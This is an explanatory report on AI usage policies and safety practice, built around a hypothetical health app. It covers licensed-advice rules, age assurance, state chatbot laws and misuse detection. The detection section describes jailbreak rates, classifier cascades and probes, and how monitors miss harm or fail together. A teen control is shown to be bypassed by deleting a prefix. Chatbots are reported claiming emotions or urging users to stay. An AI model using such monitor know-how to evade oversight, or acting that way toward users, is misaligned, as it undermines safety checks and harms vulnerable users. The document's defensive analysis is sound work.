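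Monitoring can detect a user asking for a toxin, or an app that looked honest but has become a phishing tool, but it can't easily detect missing safeguards, such as a crisis line the app never displays or a clinician the developer never hired. Those gaps may be discovered only after someone is hurt.

A deployer can combine the two approaches well at small scale. The health app's operator can monitor continuously and still require internal approval whenever a new feature would move the app into a different part of the policy, such as from general information to personal advice. A company that launches one such feature every few months has time to spend a week on each review.

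### The confusion over licensed advice

OpenAI's policy of October 29, 2025 prohibited using its services for "tailored advice that requires a license", such as legal or medical advice, unless a licensed professional was appropriately involved. Posts on social media soon said that ChatGPT had stopped giving medical and legal advice. Practice Source, a website about legal practice, called the rule clearer than the previous one.

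In October 2025, OpenAI merged its usage rules into one set for all its products. The old policy already required a qualified professional to review tailored legal, medical or financial advice, but that rule was in a section for companies building on OpenAI's API. The merged policy kept the rule without the section heading, so a person asking ChatGPT about a rash could reasonably think it was addressed to them. ChatGPT's behavior had not changed, as Karan Singhal, OpenAI's head of health AI, said publicly. He also said that the terms contained nothing new on this point, which was largely right.

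OpenAI's current wording fixes this by prohibiting "building or offering AI tools" that give other people such advice without a licensed professional's appropriate involvement. The rule covers the health app's company but not someone who asks about their own rash. Even under the 2025 version, the law firm Baker Donelson's *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies* advised organizations not to position or market AI tools as sources of regulated professional guidance.

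The episode is a good reason to name the responsible party in every rule. "No medical advice" could be an instruction to the user, the deployer or the model, and each would need different enforcement. A usage policy restricts what people do. The model's answers depend on its training and system prompt, so a company that wants to change the answers has to change those.

Under OpenAI's rule, whether advice "requires a license" depends on the law where the user lives, and OpenAI doesn't say how much involvement is "appropriate". That could mean a doctor approving every answer or a doctor who helped design the product and audits it monthly, and these would cost very different amounts.

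### Whether developers hold their own apps to the same standard

Deployers can fairly complain that a developer's own chat app does things they aren't allowed to do. In January 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both introduced features that let people connect their health records to ChatGPT or Claude and ask about them, with no clinician reading the replies first. If a deployer's health app used Claude to interpret a user's blood test and advise on treatment, Anthropic would require a qualified person to review the answer before the user got it.

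The wording of the policies doesn't settle the complaint. Anthropic's policy binds "anyone who submits inputs", which includes the person typing into the Claude app but not Anthropic as the app's operator. OpenAI bans offering tools that give licensed advice, and ChatGPT would largely fit that description if it gave such advice. OpenAI can also point to the disclaimer about diagnosis and treatment in its terms, but the same disclaimer would hardly excuse a deployer whose app's main feature was diagnosis.

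Some difference is reasonable. A developer knows how its own app is set up and can retrain the model when answers go wrong, but it knows little about most of its thousands of deployers, any of whom could write a system prompt telling the model to sound certain. People also tend to trust an app sold as a symptom checker more than they trust a general assistant, so they are more likely to act on its answers without asking anyone else.

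These reasons justify checking unknown deployers more closely. They don't show that a wrong answer about a blood test is less harmful in ChatGPT than in the health app, and a deployer with six doctors on staff may be safer. The complaint therefore seems right about personal health questions, at least until developers publish evidence that their own apps do as well without review as a deployer's app does with it. Error rates on real health questions would be one example of such evidence. The complaint is weaker elsewhere, because the bans on weapons, fraud and the abuse of children apply to users of first-party apps as much as to deployers.

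### The Illinois law on AI therapy

The law can bind both developers and deployers. In August 2025, Illinois enacted the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, which forbids any person or company from providing, advertising or offering therapy to the public in the state, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. The state's professional regulator can impose a penalty of up to $10,000 per violation.

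The act also limits how licensed therapists may use AI. They can use it for administrative work like scheduling and billing, and for supplementary work such as preparing notes, with the client's written consent if the session is recorded or transcribed. They may not let it make independent therapeutic decisions, detect clients' emotions or mental states, or communicate therapeutically with clients. AI may draft a treatment plan only if the therapist reviews and approves it.

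Illinois law goes further than the developers' policies. Under Anthropic's rules, a company could offer AI-written advice on a user's depression if a qualified person approved each message before it went out. In Illinois that might still be illegal, because the AI would be conducting the conversation. A deployer can't assume that following a usage policy satisfies the law, and Anthropic says so in its policy.

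The act exempts peer support, religious counseling, and self-help materials and educational resources that do not claim to offer therapy. A company whose general chatbot makes no such claim will probably argue that the ban doesn't apply, even though people tell the chatbot the same things they would tell a therapist. Supporters can answer that the law at least stops companies from selling software as a therapist. But it may lead companies to make their marketing vaguer without changing the conversations much. The health app can explain what depression is to a user in Chicago, but it should not offer that user a course of treatment, and its advertising should avoid the word "therapy".

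### A symptom checker under both policies

The company behind the health app now wants to add a symptom checker. A user would enter their age, symptoms and existing conditions, and the model would reply with the most likely causes and how soon to see a doctor. The company expects 3% of its 2 million weekly users to use it once a week, for a total of 60,000 checks a week.

Anthropic's medical area covers this almost word for word, since it includes interpreting an individual's symptoms for triage (judging how urgently someone needs care) or diagnosis. Under OpenAI's policy, the company has to ask whether a human would need a license to give the same advice. In most places, a human would likely need one to name a person's probable illness. OpenAI's rule on high-stakes actions would also apply if the feature acted on its conclusion, such as by canceling an appointment it judged unnecessary.

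Having clinicians approve every answer would satisfy both developers. At four minutes each, 60,000 checks a week take 4,000 hours. If each clinician reviews for 32 hours a week, the company needs 125 of them, and at $75 an hour they cost $300,000 a week. The company could also choose a more modest design.

| Design | Under Anthropic's policy | Under OpenAI's policy |
|---|---|---|
| The model names likely causes and urgency, and the user sees the reply at once | Breaks the review rule | Probably breaks the licensed-advice rule |
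| A licensed clinician approves each reply first | Acceptable if the app discloses the use of AI | Acceptable |
| Clinicians write a fixed questionnaire that determines the result; the model only phrases the questions | Outside the high-risk rules if the model exercises no judgment | Probably acceptable, depending on what "appropriate involvement" means |
| The model gives general information, and fixed warnings appear for dangerous symptoms | Outside the high-risk rules | Acceptable |

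The first and third designs may also count as medical devices, which have their own approval process. Review by a clinician can also be dangerous, because someone with crushing chest pain should not wait in a queue for approval. Anthropic's list of exclusions contains no exception for emergencies. A fixed warning solves this by immediately showing the signs of a heart attack and the emergency number whenever a user mentions chest pain. Clinicians have written the rule in advance, so the model makes no judgment about the individual.

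Suppose the company picks the last design. Its internal policy then needs a sentence like "The symptom feature must not diagnose users or advise them on treatment." But two reviewers would soon disagree about what that wording means.

The company should first define a violation as a reply that applies medical knowledge to facts about a particular person in order to name or rank probable conditions, judge how urgently that person needs care, or recommend a treatment. The fixed warnings do not count. Because the definition covers only replies, a user who asks "Do I have appendicitis?" has not broken the rule.

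Borderline examples show what the definition allows. The app may say "Migraine often makes people sensitive to light", but not "Your headache and sensitivity to light suggest migraine" or "People with your symptoms usually have migraine", which sounds general but is about the user. If the user says that a doctor has diagnosed migraine, the app may explain the diagnosis but not give an opinion on whether the doctor was right. It may say "See a doctor if you are worried", but not "You don't need to see a doctor", which is the most dangerous of these replies because a user who believes it may stop looking for help.

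Reviewers need guidance on how to read a case. They should look at the earlier messages, since "that is usually migraine" means something different if the user has just described their own headache. A reply that breaks the rule still breaks it if it includes words like "might" or ends with a disclaimer. If a reviewer still can't decide, a clinician does, and the case is added to the examples.

The company can test the guidance by having two reviewers apply it to the same 200 replies. Suppose each marks 20 replies as violations, but only 12 of those are the same. The reviewers still agree on 184 replies, or 92%, mostly because so many were obviously harmless. The company should study the 16 disagreements, rewrite the guidance and try again with new replies. If the reviewers now mark 20 each and 18 are the same, the rule is probably clear enough to use.

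Their decisions also provide the labels for training a classifier. A single "medical violation" label would be too coarse, because the remedies differ. Better labels would be "general information", "explains an existing diagnosis", "names a likely condition", "judges urgency", "advises on treatment" and "unclear". The company could then set a lower threshold for flagging replies that judge urgency than for replies that only name a common cold, and accept more false alarms about urgency as a result.

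The last step is to set the penalty, which here falls mainly on the product. The app withholds a reply that breaks the rule and shows general information instead. If a bad reply has already reached someone, staff send that person a correction. The company should also decide in advance when to switch the feature off. If reviewers check a random 1,000 replies in a week and find 6 violations, the rate is 0.6%, or about 360 of the 60,000 checks. Management might tolerate that for a week if all six replies named a cold. But if even one reply told someone with chest pain to stay at home, the company should turn the feature off that day.

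Users who press the app for a diagnosis should face no penalty, since most of them are only worried. The deployer, however, may face one from Anthropic. Anthropic used to act when it learned of a violation, but since November it may warn, limit or suspend a customer it only suspects of one. The deployer should therefore keep its definition of a diagnosis, its test results and a record of each correction where it can find them quickly.

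## Setting age limits and protections for minors

Some rules have to depend on the user's age. A health app can help a 45-year-old plan a low-calorie diet, but the same plan could harm a 14-year-old. The company that runs the app can exclude minors, admit them to a restricted version, or apply the same protections to everyone.

### Exclude, restrict or treat everyone alike

Anthropic excludes minors from the Claude app and requires users to confirm that they are at least 18 when they open an account. Anthropic said in December 2025 that its classifiers also flag users who say in a conversation that they are under 18, and that it disables accounts it confirms belong to minors. Excluding minors means the company doesn't have to design a teen version, but a minor who gets past the check receives the adult product and has a good reason to hide their age.

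Many minors will try to use AI chat products. A 2026 survey cited in the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* found that 67% of American 9- to 17-year-olds had used AI chatbots. The institute is part of Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates media for families.

OpenAI allows users aged 13 and over. Since August 18, 2026, users it knows or suspects are under 18 get ChatGPT for Teens, a set of restrictions and extra features within the ordinary app.

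Character.AI took a middle course in November 2025, ending open-ended chats for minors but letting them keep other features, such as guided stories. It is unclear how long these limits will last, because the company filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 and a new owner or licensee would not necessarily keep them. *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) says that the platform is still running but will close if no suitable buyer appears. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026), Disney has opened the bidding for a license to the technology at $20 million.

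Giving all users the same protections removes most of the need to know anyone's age. The April version of the California bill AB 2023 would have let companies either verify ages or give all users specified protections, according to a California Assembly (2026) summary. Uniform protections work well where adults lose little. For example, a health app can ban romantic role-play for everyone because nobody needs it there. But removing frank information about drugs or contraception would make the app worse for adults, and for many teenagers too.

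### Finding out who is a minor

The least intrusive method is self-declaration, in which the user enters a birth date or ticks a box. Most of its errors are minors recorded as adults, since a 12-year-old can easily claim to be 18. An adult who mistypes the year needs a way to correct it, but a teenager could use unrestricted editing to pass as an adult. The company should therefore accept a change from adult to minor immediately, but ask for evidence before accepting a change from minor to adult.

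A 2025 California law, AB 1043, shifts age collection from apps to the operating system, which collects the user's age during device setup and sends apps an age bracket. The age is still declared, not verified, though a parent may be the one who enters it.

Predicting age from behavior uses data the company already has. OpenAI's model bases its estimate on how long the account has existed, when the user is active, usage patterns, conversation topics and the user's stated age. It can mistake a teacher who asks about algebra homework every evening for a pupil, or a teenager who asks about tax for an adult.

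The Youth AI Safety Institute registered test accounts as adults and used them over many days. None of the accounts switched to the teen version, even when testers said they were 13 and the chatbot acknowledged it. Test accounts don't behave quite like real teenagers, and a model that relies on activity times may need longer to estimate a user's age. The result is therefore a poor estimate of recall, the share of minors the system identifies, but the failure to act on a direct statement of age is harder to excuse.

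Suppose 5% of the health app's 2 million weekly users are minors, or 100,000 people, and the company tries two thresholds for an age predictor. The rates are invented.

| Threshold | Recall | False positive rate | Minors identified | Minors missed | Adults treated as minors | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 90% | 5% | 90,000 | 10,000 | 95,000 | 49% |
| High | 70% | 1% | 70,000 | 30,000 | 19,000 | 79% |

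At the low threshold, more than half of the people in the teen version are adults. Whether that is acceptable depends on what those adults lose. If the teen version only removes diet plans and a few other features, the company can tolerate many mistakes. If the company bars minors from the app, the same threshold would lock out 95,000 adults, so it would have to let more minors through or first check ages another way.

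A misclassified adult usually has to pass a more intrusive age check to leave the teen version. When OpenAI introduced age prediction in January 2026, it sent such users to Persona, an identity-checking company, to confirm their age. If 60% of the health app's misclassified adults completed such a check, 38,000 would still be in the teen version at the low threshold and 7,600 at the high one. Some would have refused to send a photograph to a health app, and others would never have noticed the restriction.

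Face estimation software estimates a user's age from a selfie. In 2024 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested six algorithms and reported an average error of about 3.1 years for the best on a set of visa photographs. Errors were generally larger for women's faces. An error of that size matters a great deal when a user is close to 18. A company can require an estimated age of at least 21 to keep out more 17-year-olds, but many 19-year-olds will then fail and need another way to prove their age.

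That route is normally an identity document, which gives an exact birth date and often a name and address. Because a teenager can borrow a sibling's card, some checks compare the document with a live selfie. Adults who have no valid document, or who no longer resemble their photograph, need a person who can review other evidence. The health app should ask for documents only from people who dispute a prediction and fail or decline the face check, since asking all 2 million users would mean collecting sensitive records mostly from adults.

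### What a teenager gets

*OpenAI tightens AI rules for teens but concerns remain* (Knutsson, 2025) summarizes the four principles behind OpenAI's rules for users aged 13 to 17. The model should put safety ahead of the teenager's freedom, encourage support from people offline, be warm without treating teenagers as adults, and remind them that it is not human.

The model must avoid romantic role-play and first-person sexual or violent role-play, even when it isn't graphic. This limit also applies in fictional, historical or educational settings, so ChatGPT may refuse when a pupil asks it to speak as a soldier in battle. The model should also take extra care with body image and eating, and should not help a teenager hide risky behavior from caregivers. The updated rules forbid the model from suggesting that it has a body, feelings for the user or consciousness.

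The app adds its own restrictions. A setting that reduces sensitive content is on by default, and the teenager can't turn it off. A parent who links their account can set Quiet Hours, manage some other settings and receive alerts in a few high-risk situations. The parent can also set Study Hours, during which eligible new chats open in a mode that gives hints and questions instead of answers.

The Youth AI Safety Institute ran the same tests before and after the August launch, using more than 4,000 prompts in all. The chatbot still refused explicit sexual role-play, but the study controls failed because a teenager could leave a parent's Study Hours by deleting the "@study" prefix from a message. The chatbot also still talked like a friend when testers treated it as a person. The institute, which takes some of its funding from AI companies, rated ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk. OpenAI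 replied that the testing did not reflect how its safeguards for teenagers work, as Bot Mutiny's *Common Sense Rates ChatGPT for Teens an Unacceptable Risk* (2026) reports. That might explain differences in how the model answered, but it hardly explains why a pupil could leave Study Hours by deleting a prefix.

Parental controls do not protect a teenager whose parents never link an account or who opens a second account posing as an adult, so the default settings matter more than the optional ones.

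### State laws and federal bills

*What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) counts twelve state companion bot laws as of September 1, 2026. All twelve require disclosure of AI and a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, but their rules for minors differ. On September 10, Governor Gavin Newsom signed another, California's SB 1119 (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*). It adds to the state's SB 243 of 2025. *Companion chatbots* (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2026) describes the duties under SB 243.

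| Law | Status in December 2026 | Main rules for minors |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | In force | Disclose AI, remind minors to take breaks, prevent sexually explicit material |
| California, SB 1119 | Signed in September | Limit time with chatbots, build in mental health resources |
| Colorado | Starts in 2027 | Estimate age by "commercially reasonable" methods; take measures against explicit content and simulated emotional dependence |
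| Georgia | Starts in 2027 | Estimate age where this is proportionate to the risk of access to sexually explicit features; other protections |
| Connecticut | Starts in 2027 | Do not offer a companion bot to minors if it is foreseeably capable of listed harmful interactions |
| Hawaii | In force | Reasonable measures, generally against sexual content, manipulation and dependence |
| Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Washington | Start in 2027 | Broadly similar to Hawaii, with differences in detail |
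| New York; Rhode Island | In force; starts in 2027 | No heightened duties for minors |

Most of these laws apply the extra duties only when the company knows, or has reason to know, that a user is a minor, which could discourage companies from checking. Colorado and Georgia remove some of that incentive by requiring companies to estimate users' ages. Connecticut's rule is stricter in another way, because it depends on what the bot is capable of. Almost any general model can produce something harmful if a user tries hard enough, so a cautious company may exclude minors in Connecticut.

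Most of the laws cover only bots with humanlike features that keep up a relationship over time, so the health app would probably fall outside them. Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska use broader wording that could include any bot simulating human conversation, though they too have exceptions for business and narrow uses. Connecticut also forbids offering minors a companion bot that could foreseeably provide mental health services, with tight exceptions. A deployer whose app discusses depression with teenagers should get legal advice on Connecticut's law before 2027.

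These laws cover less than their number suggests. NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026) reported that the technology industry had heavy input into many state bills, and that some enacted in 2026 exempt most of the popular chatbots. Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* compared six similar bills and found that all but Georgia's had an exemption for web applications that could cover companies such as Google and Meta. The bills also restricted lawsuits by victims, and the most restrictive let only the state attorney general enforce them. Some industry involvement in drafting is useful because companies know which rules they can carry out, but it is much harder to justify exempting the products most teenagers use for that reason.

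No federal law yet specifically requires chatbot companies to test for or guard against harm to children, as Americans for Responsible Innovation noted on November 30. The House passed a package on children's online safety in June, and the Senate Commerce Committee unanimously advanced a rival package in August. *Meta, Google Online Child Safety Rules Advance in US Senate* (Birnbaum, 2026) reports that the Senate package would require AI companies to offer "family accounts" through which parents manage a child's access. The Senate package would also require technology companies to "exercise reasonable care" to prevent harm to minors, which the House version would not.

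The GUARD Act would penalize companies for making sexually explicit chatbots available to minors. As introduced, it would also have required age verification and barred minors from AI companions. The bill had no date for a vote in the full Senate when Tech Policy Press' *States Step In Where Congress Stalls on AI Safeguards for Kids* appeared in June. The SAFE KIDS Act, introduced on June 23 according to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026), proposes a broader framework for safety, privacy and parental control.

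### Whether to impose a duty of care

A duty of care would require chatbot companies to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm to minors, and let courts hold them liable if they don't. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants Congress to enact one, argues that companies can quietly drop voluntary safeguards and have a commercial interest in keeping children talking. Teenagers may also move to apps with weaker protections, which one careful company can't prevent. The group wants companies to evaluate their products for minors before release and publish the results.

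A broad duty can also cover harms that nobody listed in advance. A 2023 law banning particular kinds of content would probably have missed a chatbot that gradually discourages a lonely child from seeing friends.

Opponents worry that companies would respond by shutting teenagers out. Newsom vetoed AB 1064, a bill resembling Connecticut's rule, in 2025 partly for this reason. In his veto message, reproduced in a California Legislature analysis, he objected to preparing young people for AI by "preventing their use of these tools altogether." *AI Companions Risk Over Regulation With State Legislation* (2025), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, points to benefits that would be lost, such as patient tutoring and support at any hour. Business groups have also long argued that private lawsuits encourage frivolous claims. The term "reasonable" is vague, so a small deployer may learn what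 it should have done only after a court has ruled.

Colorado's proposed rules may partly address the vagueness by listing what the attorney general would consider, including how well the safeguards work and whether the company tested, monitored, repaired and documented them. With factors like these, the case for a duty seems stronger than the case against it, as long as the duty requires reasonable precautions and not a guarantee that no model will ever misbehave. The case would be weaker under a rule like Connecticut's, where even a careful company can't be sure it complies.

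### Knowing a user's age while collecting less data

Every age-assurance method better than self-declaration requires more data about people, including children, so checking users' ages conflicts with limiting data collection. A proposed class action filed against OpenAI in California federal court on October 13, 2026 shows how difficult that conflict can become. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, describe the case alongside state suits that accuse the company of failing to take proper steps to find out whether users are children.

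Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Sued in Class Action Over Children's ChatGPT Data* (2026) describes a lawsuit that a parent brought on behalf of two children in Hawaii, aged 12 and 16. The parent alleges that a child can open an account by giving a name, claiming to be at least 13 and clicking "Continue". The parent also alleges that OpenAI then collects health details, family information, photographs and voice recordings, builds a profile of each child and trains its models on the data, all without effective parental consent.

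The plaintiffs rely on two California statutes. Under one, a minor's claim to have a parent's consent does not count as consent. The other limits the contracts a minor can make, and the plaintiffs argue that it makes ChatGPT's terms void from the start, including the arbitration clause. They want to represent everyone in the United States who accepted the terms while under 18 and then entered any data, from November 2022 onward. They ask for restitution and an equity stake in OpenAI, or its cash value. No court has ruled on any of this.

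Under the plaintiffs' theory, a minor belongs to the class whatever age they typed, even a 16-year-old who claimed to be 30. If the same law applied to the health app's terms, the company would therefore be exposed to claims from the 10,000 minors that even its low-threshold predictor missed each week. To get parental consent, the company would have to establish who the parent is, which means collecting data about a second person. Predicting age from a child's bedtime and conversation topics is also a form of profiling, even if it is done to protect the child.

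OpenAI can meet both demands up to a point, because a company can learn that someone is under 18 without keeping the evidence or using it for anything else. The health app could have an outside firm check a selfie or document, return only "over 18" or "not confirmed", and delete the image. It could keep its age predictor's output away from advertising and delete the inputs on a short schedule. It could also leave the chats of likely minors, and of anyone whose age is uncertain, out of training. At the low threshold, that would exclude at least 185,000 users a week, 95,000 of them adults, but the loss of training data would be small compared with the harm of mistakenly training on minors' chats.

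These measures would not defeat the argument that a minor's contract is void. To do that, the company would need either to get a parent's valid consent before a child's first message or to offer minors a version that requires no account and stores nothing they type. The second option would protect their privacy best, but the app could no longer connect a teenager's question about sleeping tablets with what they wrote the week before.

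## Detecting misuse automatically

The misuse a company can detect depends on the tools it uses to scan users' text and on how much of that text it keeps. OpenAI said in April 2026 that it looks for planned violence using classifiers, reasoning models, hash matching and blocklists.

### What each tool does

A classifier gives text or an image a score, such as 0.83 for self-harm. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes the company's classifiers as Claude models, either given instructions or specially trained for the task. A probe is a much smaller classifier that reads the chat model's internal activity instead of its text. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, built one that caught 93.1% of harmful passages in the work of AI agents, while a separate language model reading the text caught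 72.7%. The probe reduced the system's output speed by only 0.6%, though it needed an extra processor. Its threshold allowed it to flag up to 5% of harmless sessions, which is acceptable for choosing sessions to check more closely but would give human reviewers far too many to read.

Classifiers tend to miss harmful text that doesn't resemble their training examples and to flag harmless text that does. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) found that Anthropic's classifiers often flagged requests for help with a résumé, perhaps because résumés contain so much personal information. They also flagged the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters. But they flagged only 31% of a group of role-play conversations that a model had rated as concerning.

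A reasoning model reads the content alongside a written policy and works out how the policy applies before giving a verdict. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* describes an internal tool of this kind, Safety Reasoner, which the company trained by rewarding it for matching human experts' judgments. OpenAI can change the policy faster than it could retrain a classifier, so it often starts with strict rules when it launches a model. However, safety reasoning needs a lot of computing power, and has taken up to 16% of OpenAI's total in some launches, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly*.

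The public version, gpt-oss-safeguard, is free to download, and OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains how to write a policy for it. The health app's company could give it the definition of a diagnosis from its internal rules, along with the borderline examples about migraine. The company could probably start with the smaller version, because the larger one did no better on two moderation tests in OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard*. According to the same report, a classifier trained on tens of thousands of well-labeled examples can still outperform a model reasoning directly from the policy. A reasoning model also can't make up for a vague policy, and it will miss whatever the policy's writers left out.

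Hash matching computes a short code, or hash, from an uploaded image and compares it with the hashes of known child sexual abuse material. It checks only for a match and does not interpret the image. It misses new material, which has no entry in the database, and cannot detect misuse in an ordinary text conversation. Anthropic sent 15,079 reports to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the first half of 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). Hash matching produced 12,614 of them, and a classifier for previously unknown images produced 2,018. Anthropic runs hash matching on its own products, so a deployer whose users can upload images, such as photographs of a rash, should arrange its own.

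A blocklist contains fixed items, such as words, web addresses or accounts, and checking against it returns either a match or no match. Anthropic and its search supplier use one to keep illegal pages out of search results. Blocklists are fast and cheap to run, but they miss everything that isn't listed and ignore context. If the health app put "overdose" on a blocklist, it would block a message from a parent whose child had just swallowed some tablets. The company should list only items that are unacceptable in every context.

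### From one message to a group of accounts

The same tool can give different results depending on whether it scores a single message, a whole conversation, an account's history, or several accounts together.

Checking single messages is enough when the harm is in the text itself, as with a threat or a wrong dose. It also takes the least computation and requires no storage. But the meaning of a message often depends on what came before. OpenAI trained ChatGPT to make better use of earlier warning signs within a long conversation, and safe responses in its hardest tests improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm but only 16% for harm to others. OpenAI gave no starting rates, so the second gain may be smaller because more of those responses were already safe.

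Some harm builds up gradually, so no single message contains it. For example, one affectionate reply from a chatbot is usually harmless, but a long series of them may encourage dependence. In *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, Akpinar, Kim and their Microsoft colleagues (2026) chose eight behaviors to look for in a chatbot's replies, including claiming to have emotions, asking the user to stay for the chatbot's sake, and presenting itself as better than human company. Their detectors score each reply separately, and a company can then count the results over time. In one set of long conversations, the behaviors appeared together and persisted from one reply to the next far more often than expected by chance. This doesn't show that any user was harmed, because harm depends on the person and a chat company usually can't observe it.

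An account's history can reveal repetition. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) recommends watching for near-copies of requests the model has already refused, and for sudden changes in what a user is trying to do. In the health app, a single question about lethal doses might come from someone who has just read a news story, but the company should be worried if the same question comes every night for two weeks. Old information can mislead, however. Someone who wrote about suicide in March may be well by June, and a detector that never discards old messages would keep flagging that person as at risk.

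A coordinated operation can be detected only by comparing accounts. Tamkin and colleagues describe a large set of accounts that all asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but together they were evidence of automated abuse, and Anthropic removed the accounts. Linking accounts can also reveal that a dangerous person has a second one, like the account OpenAI missed before the shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. But the links are often uncertain. Family members or library visitors may share one computer, and a company that bans everyone connected to it will punish people who have done nothing wrong.

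Each larger unit requires the company to keep more text for longer. A sensible rule is to use the smallest unit in which the harm is visible. For the health app, this would mean checking individual replies for wrong doses and an account's recent history for suicide risk.

### Blocking at once or scanning afterwards

A real-time check can prevent harm, but it delays the reply, and each false alarm denies a user an answer. A scan that runs later can use a slower model and more context, but by then the user has read the reply, and an agent may have sent an email. The later scan's false alarms waste reviewers' time and take away some of the user's privacy.

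Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers mainly guard against help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. According to *Exstill* (2026), a paper on chip design that reviews several such systems, the first version scored each reply as it appeared and stopped it when the score crossed a threshold. The success rate of synthetic jailbreaks fell from 86% to 4.4%, but the system used 23.7% more computing and refused an additional 0.38% of ordinary traffic.

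*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a cascade that reduced both computation and false alarms. Like OpenAI's two-tier monitor, it has a first stage that uses little computation and passes suspicious exchanges to a second stage that uses more. In an early version, about 10% of traffic reached the second stage. The final version flagged 0.05% of real traffic, or 500 exchanges in a million, compared with 3,800 under the old system. Most of the 500 were probably harmless, since few people ask for help with such weapons. Anthropic measured the rate by running the system on live traffic without letting it block anything, so it knew the rate before any user was affected.

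A cascade has two thresholds: the screen's limits missed harm, and the expensive later stage's limits wrongful refusals. Anthropic set its screen's threshold low enough to catch the vast majority of known attacks. It set the later stage's threshold so that, on its own, that stage would flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with AI. Akpinar and colleagues similarly chose the highest screen threshold that still caught at least 90% of the cases in a development set. On separate test data, their whole cascade had a precision of 86% and a recall of 76%. When they ran it on WildChat, the screen alone removed 97.1% of the calls to the expensive model. One person supplied all the human labels, so the accuracy figures partly reflect that person's judgment.

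*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a paper on Google's detectors, traces the idea of a cascade to software from 2001 that recognized objects in images by quickly rejecting the parts that contained none. Even with a cascade, the stage that uses the most computing power can be too slow for a live chat. *Exstill* notes that OpenAI sometimes runs Safety Reasoner separately from the reply so the user doesn't have to wait for it.

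A detector that correctly identifies misuse of an agent can still be useless if it flags so early that it interrupts work that may be innocent, or only after data has been stolen. For *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) assembled about 6,200 transcripts of agents at work. In the harmful ones, they marked the stretch from the agent's first harmful commitment to the moment it achieved the harmful goal, and they credited a detector only if its first flag fell within that stretch. When the harmful goal was spread over several requests, the researchers' own detectors scored 0.95 on a standard measure that ignores timing, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, but every detector did poorly on timing.

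The health app should check each reply for wrong doses before it appears, because a frightened user may act on the dose within minutes. It also needs to look for patterns across an account, but it can do this every few hours as long as an immediate check still detects anyone who is in danger now.

### Why most flags can be false

Suppose 12,000 people, or 1 in 100,000 of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users, are planning violence, and OpenAI runs a detector with 90% recall and a 0.1% false positive rate. These rates are invented, but the arithmetic would be similar for any harm this rare.

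The detector correctly flags 10,800 of the 12,000. It also wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else, or about 1.2 million people, so only 0.9% of the roughly 1.21 million flags are correct. If a reviewer needs ten minutes for each case and works 40 hours a week, OpenAI needs about 5,000 reviewers.

Now OpenAI adds a second detector that checks only the flagged cases. It keeps 90% of the true flags and 1% of the false ones. That leaves about 21,700 cases, 45% of them real, which 90 reviewers can handle. The table repeats the calculation for the health app with the same rates.

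| | ChatGPT | Health app |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly users | 1.2 billion | 2 million |
| Users planning violence | 12,000 | 20 |
| True flags from the first detector | 10,800 | 18 |
| False flags from the first detector | About 1.2 million | About 2,000 |
| Precision | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| True flags after the second detector | 9,720 | 16 |
| False flags after the second detector | About 12,000 | 20 |
| Precision | 45% | 45% |
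| Reviewers needed with one detector | About 5,000 | 8 |
| Reviewers needed with both | 90 | 1, for 6 hours a week |

The health app's company couldn't afford to pay eight people to read about 2,000 flags a week, but one trained employee can read the second detector's 36 flags in a day.

However, at ChatGPT's scale, the second detector also discards the flags on 1,080 people who really are planning violence, in addition to the 1,200 whom the first detector missed. Total recall falls from 90% to 81%. Whether this is acceptable depends on the alternative. With only 90 reviewers and no second detector, OpenAI could read less than 2% of the flags and would reach fewer than 200 of the 10,800 real cases that the first detector flagged.

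Lowering the first detector's threshold doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose a lower threshold raised recall to 95% but raised the false positive rate to 1%. OpenAI would catch 600 more people at the first stage, but it would also flag almost 11 million more who weren't planning any harm.

The calculation also assumes that the two detectors make their mistakes independently, which is optimistic. *Agentic Security* (2026), a review of AI tools for testing computer security, notes that cascades in general remove fewer false flags than multiplying their error rates would imply if both stages use the same family of models with different instructions, because the stages tend to fail on the same inputs. If the second detector repeated the first one's mistake in a tenth of the false flags, about 140,500 cases would remain, 7% of them real, and OpenAI would need nearly 600 reviewers instead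 of 90. A company should therefore measure the second detector on cases that the first has already flagged, rather than rely on its score from a general test.

Very rare cases also make it hard to check how much a detector misses. The health app's first detector misses 2 people out of 2 million. If staff read the chats of 10,000 unflagged users chosen at random, they would have about a 1% chance of finding one of the two. For harms this rare, staff would learn more by reading conversations that scored just below the threshold and by testing the detector on realistic conversations written by experts.

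### How common the real cases are

Signs of suicidal planning are much more common than 1 in 100,000. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives estimates of three kinds of distress among the company's users. The table applies these estimates to 2 million users for comparison.

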